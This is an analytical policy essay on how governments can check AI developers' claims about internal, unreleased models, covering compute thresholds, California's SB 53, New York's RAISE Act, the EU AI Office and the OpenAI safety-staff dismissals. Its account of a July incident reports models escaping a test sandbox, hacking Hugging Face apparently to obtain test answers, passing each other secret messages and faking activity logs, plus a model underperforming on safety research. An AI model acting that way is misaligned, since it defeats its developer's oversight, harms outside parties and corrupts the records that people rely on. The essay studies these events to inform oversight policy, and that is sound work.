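Even an exact figure for training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support her.

Better algorithms let developers build an equally good model with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden signed the order would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in December 2026. The 95% interval gives a range of about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, all far below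 the threshold.

A model can be more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is even more relevant to unreleased models, because faster growth in training compute did not explain it. An official who received only Anthropic's compute totals could have missed it.

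Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training V3's base model by rewarding it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of V3's main training run. Other developers have since used much more compute for this stage.

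The first formula also undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many attempts before it can learn from them. The proposed rule counted reinforcement learning as training but did not make clear whether that included writing the attempts. Even a carefully calculated total does not show what the model learned. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's tendency to do worse on safety research grew during reinforcement learning, which no compute report would have shown.

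Distillation transfers ability from one model to another with very little compute. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models on them. One of these, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6% on the same competition. The same Alibaba model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model trained on each one twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Including the original training of Alibaba's model, the total is roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the order's threshold.

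Developers also distil models that belong to other companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Anthropic did not establish how much this improved their models. But if the accusation is right, some of those models' ability came from compute that would appear only in Anthropic's records.

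A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek raised its model's score on competition problems from 71.0% to 86.7% without further training by having it answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Claude Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the British institute's token limit. A company can spend far more on a question from its own researchers than a customer would pay, so the same weights, with the same training compute, may be considerably more capable when deployed internally than when offered to customers.

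A developer could also split its training into several runs. Four runs of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, each starting from the previous run's weights, add up to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Biden's order applied to any "model that was trained using" more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which suggests adding the runs together. But the proposed rule applied to any "training run" above that figure, so a company could have argued that none of the four counted. A regulator could close this gap by counting all the training that contributed to a model's weights.

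No public evidence shows that a company has split a run to avoid reporting, but developers often train in stages for ordinary reasons. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which it made by training V3's base model on about 840 billion more tokens. Under a rule that counts each run separately, a company could improve an internal model in this way for years without reporting it.

### Using compute to decide where to look

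Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, not as a measure of risk. Compute suits this purpose because officials can measure it, companies can estimate it before training, and large amounts are so expensive that a threshold affects very few companies. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would cost far more, and officials would first have to know that the models existed.

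The evidence on distillation supports them to some extent. DeepSeek's small models learned from R1, and the companies that Anthropic accused wanted answers from Claude. Somebody has to build a strong model before others can copy it, and that usually takes a lot of compute. A regulator that watches the largest training runs will miss many of the copies but has a good chance of knowing about the original, which is more important to find if its developer has kept it in-house.

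Research on algorithms also gives the filter some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, so small models had benefited much less than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern holds, the companies with the most chips also gain the most from new algorithms, and an unknown developer with a small cluster is less likely to overtake them.

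The filter works less well for choosing among one company's models. A large developer may have dozens of snapshots and specialised versions, and the most dangerous one may have used only slightly more compute than the rest. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead, once its spending on AI research passes a certain level. The rules would then cover all of its internal models, including distilled ones and those trained in several short runs. A compute threshold would still help find newcomers that spend little on research but have rented a very large cluster.

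## California's and New York's laws on reporting internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, even models they never release. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

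### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 counts all the computing used to train a model toward its threshold, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into several runs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster AI research is not on this list, so a company might send California accurate reports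 that leave out how much AI is speeding up its work.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little.

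The developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of whether using its models internally could cause a catastrophe. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law does not specify which tests the developer must run or how long the summary must be. A developer that assessed nothing during a quarter would arguably not have to send a summary, unless its framework required an assessment.

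For a model that stays in-house, this confidential summary replaces a public report. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Anthropic's internal "Model 2" would not need a transparency report unless the company gave the model to a third party.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban covers the confidential summaries because it is not limited to public statements. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so a company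 that sincerely believed the result of a careless test could still be liable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A start-up that trained an enormous model for its own research might have no revenue. It would then not have to send the state summaries about internal use, and it would not face this penalty for lying about the model.

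### What California can do with a summary it doubts

SB 53 gives the state no power to audit a company, inspect its offices, demand the results behind a summary or test a model. The Office of Emergency Services can ask questions, but the law does not require the company to answer. The office must review incident reports, but it does not have to review the internal-use summaries.

Few other people will see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will cover only incidents.

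If officials suspect that a summary is false, California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony under general powers, older than SB 53, to investigate suspected violations of state law. If the state sued, it could demand more evidence. But these powers are most useful when somebody already has a reason to be suspicious, and reading a well-written false summary wouldn't give them one.

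California's SB 53 requires a company to keep for five years whatever it redacts from its published documents. It has no such rule for the test results behind a confidential summary, so that evidence may be gone by the time someone tries to check the summary.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The second part is generous, since the statute provides no specific means of verification. The report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can recognise a weak assessment.

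### The stronger versions that failed

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, it would have required leading companies to undergo annual outside audits of their safety practices and to have a way to shut down their models. The auditors could have compared each company's safety claims with its records, which no California official can now do routinely.

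According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 also covers only very large models, so it did not solve that problem.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, which no major developer was doing as of July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

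The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a second Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

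The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releases. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The maximum fines had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and the amendments cut both by 90%. But the duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments, which matters for unreleased models, was new in the amendments, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

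The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but gives officials somewhat more power.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
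| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | No provision | At the office's discretion |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add reporting duties | None | Yes, to improve safety and transparency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
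| Express power to audit, inspect or test | None | None |

The power of New York's office to add reporting duties is potentially the most important difference between the two laws. The office could require companies to submit complete assessments, test instructions and raw scores instead of summaries. It probably could not use this power to test a model, because the text covers only reporting and publication. Large developers will share the cost of running the office, so it may be able to hire specialists without competing for money from the state's general budget.

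New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years naming their owners, offices and contacts. The law doesn't require a list of models. Such a list would have given officials something specific to check when a company claimed to have no model stronger than those it had released.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York with a law, signed on July 6, that requires an annual outside audit of whether a large developer complies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits do not begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

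### The first year in California

Because the summaries are confidential, the public doesn't know which companies have filed them. A company on the default schedule should have sent about three by December 2026. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

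The hearing was about an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an internal hacking test. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected their test environment to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing.

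Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The fourth kind excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

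That exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI could still argue that none of this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material.

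OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded. SB 53 gave the state no power to investigate what they had left out.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack. There appears to be no public record of a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases of their agents gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and the law's reporting duty did not cover those either.

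The original RAISE Act probably would have covered the hack, because its list of incidents, quoted by the National Law Review, included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered it too. New York's amended law uses California's narrower definition, so a similar escape next year might not have to be reported in either state.

In August OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limits because they allow experimentation and let legislators build rules around demonstrated risks. Escape from a test is now a demonstrated risk, so even on that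 view there is a good case for adding it to the list.

The federal government may override the state laws before they develop much further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI. OpenAI has proposed copying the state laws into federal law and then blocking the states from regulating, a plan it calls "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

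### What an internal-use report could contain

The states let companies decide almost entirely what a summary contains, and two papers from 2026 propose what to include. Delaney and colleagues want each report to argue that a model is acceptably safe to use internally. The company would consider two dangers, a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each danger, the company would present evidence on means (whether the model or person could do serious harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them). The report would include the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Details of the defences against employees would go into a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them.

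The proposed rules would require a new report within 14 days if a change seriously undermined the previous safety argument. They would also require a report at least every three months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Under the 14-day rule, regulators would have received a full report by about March 10. Under a quarterly rule alone, a company that deployed such a model the day after filing could use it for three months before the next report.

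Charnock and colleagues also propose reporting every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They list questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and pick out four as the most valuable for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
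- which safeguards it uses
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last requires a number. A company can answer the first and third by describing its policies, and such a description is hard to disprove without seeing whether staff follow the policies.

An outsider couldn't confirm much from the report alone. Someone with access could check several of the proposed items, though each check has a weakness.

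| Proposed item | What a checker would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research ability | The same model snapshot and the full test instructions | The model underperforms, or the company supplies a weaker snapshot |
| Share of training-system changes reviewed by an expert | The complete record of changes | Reviewers approve changes without reading them |
| Spending on AI for research, compared with researchers' salaries | Payroll and chip-use records | The company sets a misleading internal price for its chips |
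| Share of internal AI use that goes to internal models | Usage logs for every model | The logs leave out a model |
| Strength of the monitoring system | Permission to attack it | The company changes the system afterwards |
| Misbehaviour during internal use | Activity logs and interviews with staff | Nobody noticed it, or the model altered the logs |

The review figure is one of the easiest to check. Suppose a company claims that experts review 95% of changes. An inspector picks 100 changes at random and finds 12 without a review. If the claim were true, fewer than one sample in 100 would contain that many unreviewed changes. The inspector would need only a few days and access to the records, but neither state's law expressly provides that access.

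Delaney and colleagues also ask for a technical annex with the prompts, software tools and scoring rules behind each test. An expert without access to the model could use the annex to judge whether a test was too weak to support the company's conclusion. This would be much better than a summary, and New York could require it under its rulemaking power.

### Whether liability can replace inspection

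Punishing false statements is much cheaper for a state than inspecting companies. The company pays for the tests and writes the reports, and officials need to investigate only when something looks wrong. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the company's in-house lawyers a reason to question an exaggerated claim before it goes out.

The fines are too small to add much to that threat. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer under SB 53, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If a company repeated a false claim in four quarterly summaries and each counted as a separate violation, it would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. Under New York's original penalties, it would have owed up to $100 million.

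The chance of getting caught understating a model's danger matters more. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so only an employee, an evaluator or an accident could reveal that it is more dangerous than the developer reported in its confidential summary. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, but they never see the summaries.

Liability also works poorly against statements that are misleading but defensible. In August, for example, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed, when its private estimate was only just below double. If a company put a sentence like that in a state summary, it could respond to any lawsuit by saying it had honestly reported its best estimate. The attorney general would also have to find out about the private estimate.

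A company can further reduce its legal risk by writing vaguely, because a statement that internal risks "remain low" is much harder to prove false than a test score. Liability therefore works best when a regulator also requires specific figures and keeps the right to check some of them. The Defense Production Act gave federal officials that combination, with inspections, sworn testimony and possible prison for wilful refusal. SB 53 doesn't require any executive to sign the summaries, and its civil penalties apply only to the company.

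## The European AI Office's powers over models kept in-house

Unlike the California and New York laws, the European Union's AI Act includes powers to check a developer's evidence. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use its AI Office to make a developer hand over documents and open a model to testers, and to fine it if it refuses. These powers apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. But the Act is mainly a law about products, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that its developer never sells.

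### From a doubt to a compelled evaluation

The Office should first hear of a large model from its developer. A company must notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the deadline as two weeks and notes that the company may dispute that its model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm across the EU. The two weeks can start before training ends, as soon as the company knows the model will pass the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, but only if it knows the model exists.

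Suppose the Office doubts a company's claim that its best model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon. The Office's scientific panel might have raised the doubt, or an employee might have done so through the Office's reporting channel. Under Article 91, the Office can ask for technical documentation, test results and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

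If the information a company provides doesn't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. When the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it doesn't have to show that this information was insufficient, so a company can't postpone testing indefinitely by responding slowly to requests.

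*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets testers demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal the test questions. The American and British testers have no legal right to any of this.

The AI Office's powers would help most with a claim that a model is not dangerously strong, because testers could examine the version that staff use. They would help much less with a claim that no stronger model exists, because the Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if it knows about it. It would have to request a list of models under Article 91 and rely on the threat of a fine to deter omissions.

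Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the company appears to have broken the Act. Withdrawal and recall would have little effect on a model that nobody outside the company has. An order to reduce the risk could still help, for example by making the company limit what the model can do on internal systems.

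Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion and a start-up with no revenue €15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This helps with unreleased models because the truth about them may take years to emerge.

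### No general power to enter premises

Neither these articles nor the 2026 procedural rules let officials enter a developer's offices or data centres. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted two years before the AI Act, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms.

The Office may be able to enter a developer's premises under EU product law. As passed in 2024, the AI Act gave the Office the powers of a market-surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and product law lets such authorities enter business premises. But these powers apply only to systems, meaning models combined with other software, and only to systems the Act covers. Officials could also use them only in Europe, while the leading American developers keep most of their researchers and records in the United States.

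### Whether the Act covers a model that nobody sells

The dispute involves several provisions of the Act and its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

| Provision | Content | Effect on an in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, or that place an AI system on it or put one into service | Excludes a model used alone, but may include a system |
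| Article 3(11) | Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" | Includes it, if the use is in Europe |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market | Excludes it |
| Article 2(6) | The Act exempts models and systems made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Excludes it, if building AI products counts as science |
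| Recital 25 | Other systems used for research stay under the Act, but product research is exempt until the system is in service or on the market | Includes it once staff put it to use |
| Recital 97, on systems | If a company builds its model into its own system and puts that into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" | Includes it |
| Recital 97, on internal use | The duties do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights | Excludes some uses and, by implication, includes the rest |

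Read literally, the Act's articles do not cover an in-house model. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity. A company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone else. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that, under the definitions taken together, the duties to document models, test them and report incidents depend on a market launch.

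The argument that the Act covers in-house models relies on the difference between a model and a system. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that a model needs tools, permissions and access to code before it can do much research, and that once it has them it is part of an AI system. A company that gives this system to its staff puts it into service, and recital 97 then treats the model inside it as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading could perversely cover in-house systems built on narrow models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

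This argument is weakest where it relies on the phrase "in the Union". If staff use the model only in San Francisco, it is hard to call that use in Europe. Pistillo also cites a part of Article 2 that covers systems whose output is used in the EU. That output might include code or training data that ends up in a European product. The argument also depends heavily on a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override them, as Pistillo acknowledges when discussing a different recital.

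A company could also claim the exemption for scientific research. In response, Pistillo points to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research to develop or scale up a product. By that standard, a model that most of a company's engineers use to build its next product would not be exempt. But the AI Act defines neither kind of research, and scientific research under the EU's data protection law is a broad category that includes privately funded work and technological development.

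In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) also warned companies that the Act may still apply to models they keep in-house. Andrš raised the question because OpenAI had found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed part in July's attack on Hugging Face.

The sentence in recital 97 on internal use offers the most practical test. Under the version in the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the training data for a chatbot sold in Europe could well meet that test.

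But the test would make the Office's authority depend on how much the company relies on the model, which is often what the Office wants to check. A company that said AI contributed little to its research would be both playing down a risk and arguing that the Office had no authority to investigate.

Many in-house versions of products are probably covered anyway. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model after its developer changes it, so a helpful-only version of a chatbot sold in Europe would not count as a separate model. The dispute therefore matters most for models with no version on sale.

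The Commission has taken a middle position. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an official who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Even if the Commission is right, it can act only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to check a claim that a model is safe to use internally. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents.

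### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives few details about how to assess a model, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies them. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The chapter also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which California's SB 53 does not.

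Signatories send the Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

The Office can use these reports to learn indirectly about a model it may have no power to test. If a developer plans to use an in-house model to help improve a chatbot, it should say so in the chatbot's report, and the Office can then ask for details under Article 91. The Code sets no such deadline for reporting on a model that never reaches the market.

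Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed or the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter because few organisations can do this work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses to sign still has its duties under the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies that have not signed to comply in some other way.

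### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models. It also asked how much access the developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

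Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received questions from the Office. The Office had decided that the documents they volunteered after the summer's incidents were insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on AI improving itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts worried that many incidents may go unreported.

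There appears to be no public record of a compelled evaluation, an order or a fine under these powers. The reported questions are a sensible start, but they are mostly about companies' practices rather than what any particular in-house model can do.

### Staff, distance and delayed launches

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, so nine of the 36 could run three assessments of that size at once. Compelled evaluations would probably take more people, because Anthropic had invited METR, whereas a company forced to cooperate might have its lawyers contest every request.

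The Commission can get expert help from the 60 members of its scientific panel, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). When it appoints experts for an evaluation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but it counts against many of the people who know internal models best. METR, for example, has staff working in Anthropic's offices.

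Most of the evidence is in the United States. Testers in Brussels could examine a model remotely, but they would depend on the company to connect them to the right snapshot and to supply complete records. The US government has already put export controls on Mythos 5, and similar controls could prohibit a company from giving European testers the access the Commission demands.

A developer can also launch a model elsewhere first. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. On a narrow reading of the Act, a model released that way is not yet on the European market, even if it is widely used in the US. A company that stayed out of Europe permanently would lose sales of a commercial model, but not of a model it never meant to sell.

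The Office has more influence over a company that sells other models in Europe, because it can question the company about those models and base a fine on its worldwide turnover. A start-up with no European customers or assets that trained a model in the United States for its own research could probably ignore the Office, even if a court decided that the AI Act covered its model.

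## Employees as a check: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Government testers can examine only the models they know about, and usually only the snapshot a company gives them. Employees can reveal that the company left something out of a report or has a model it never declared. If an employee reveals a stronger model, that can disprove a company's claim that none exists, although employees' silence can't prove the claim.

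In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India, before OpenAI had released the model. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that its safety board had not approved GPT-4 at the time. Microsoft denied the test and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee reported it. Regulators could have tested GPT-4 thoroughly without learning that people in India were already using it.

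Employees also exposed a gap in what OpenAI told Congress this year. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two of them warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that House Democrats, who learned of the warnings from The New York Times, later complained that OpenAI had left them out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter.

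### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the news came out on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

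OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on September 1 about Astra, then a new model. The article described a design that improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

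OpenAI publicly called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that the company did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken.

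The researchers deny leaking to The Information and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Their open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the dismissals left colleagues "guessing where the line is". Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak reports being told, orally and not in writing, that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
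- Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. After opening a sensitive email by mistake, Wang told the executive "within minutes".
- Balesni blames talking too much to outside safety organisations. The letter says Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

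The public evidence does not settle who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so some contact with its staff was unsurprising, but that doesn't show what these chats were about. OpenAI can't publish a secret to prove somebody leaked it, but it could name the policies or show its evidence to an outside reviewer in confidence. No such review has been reported.

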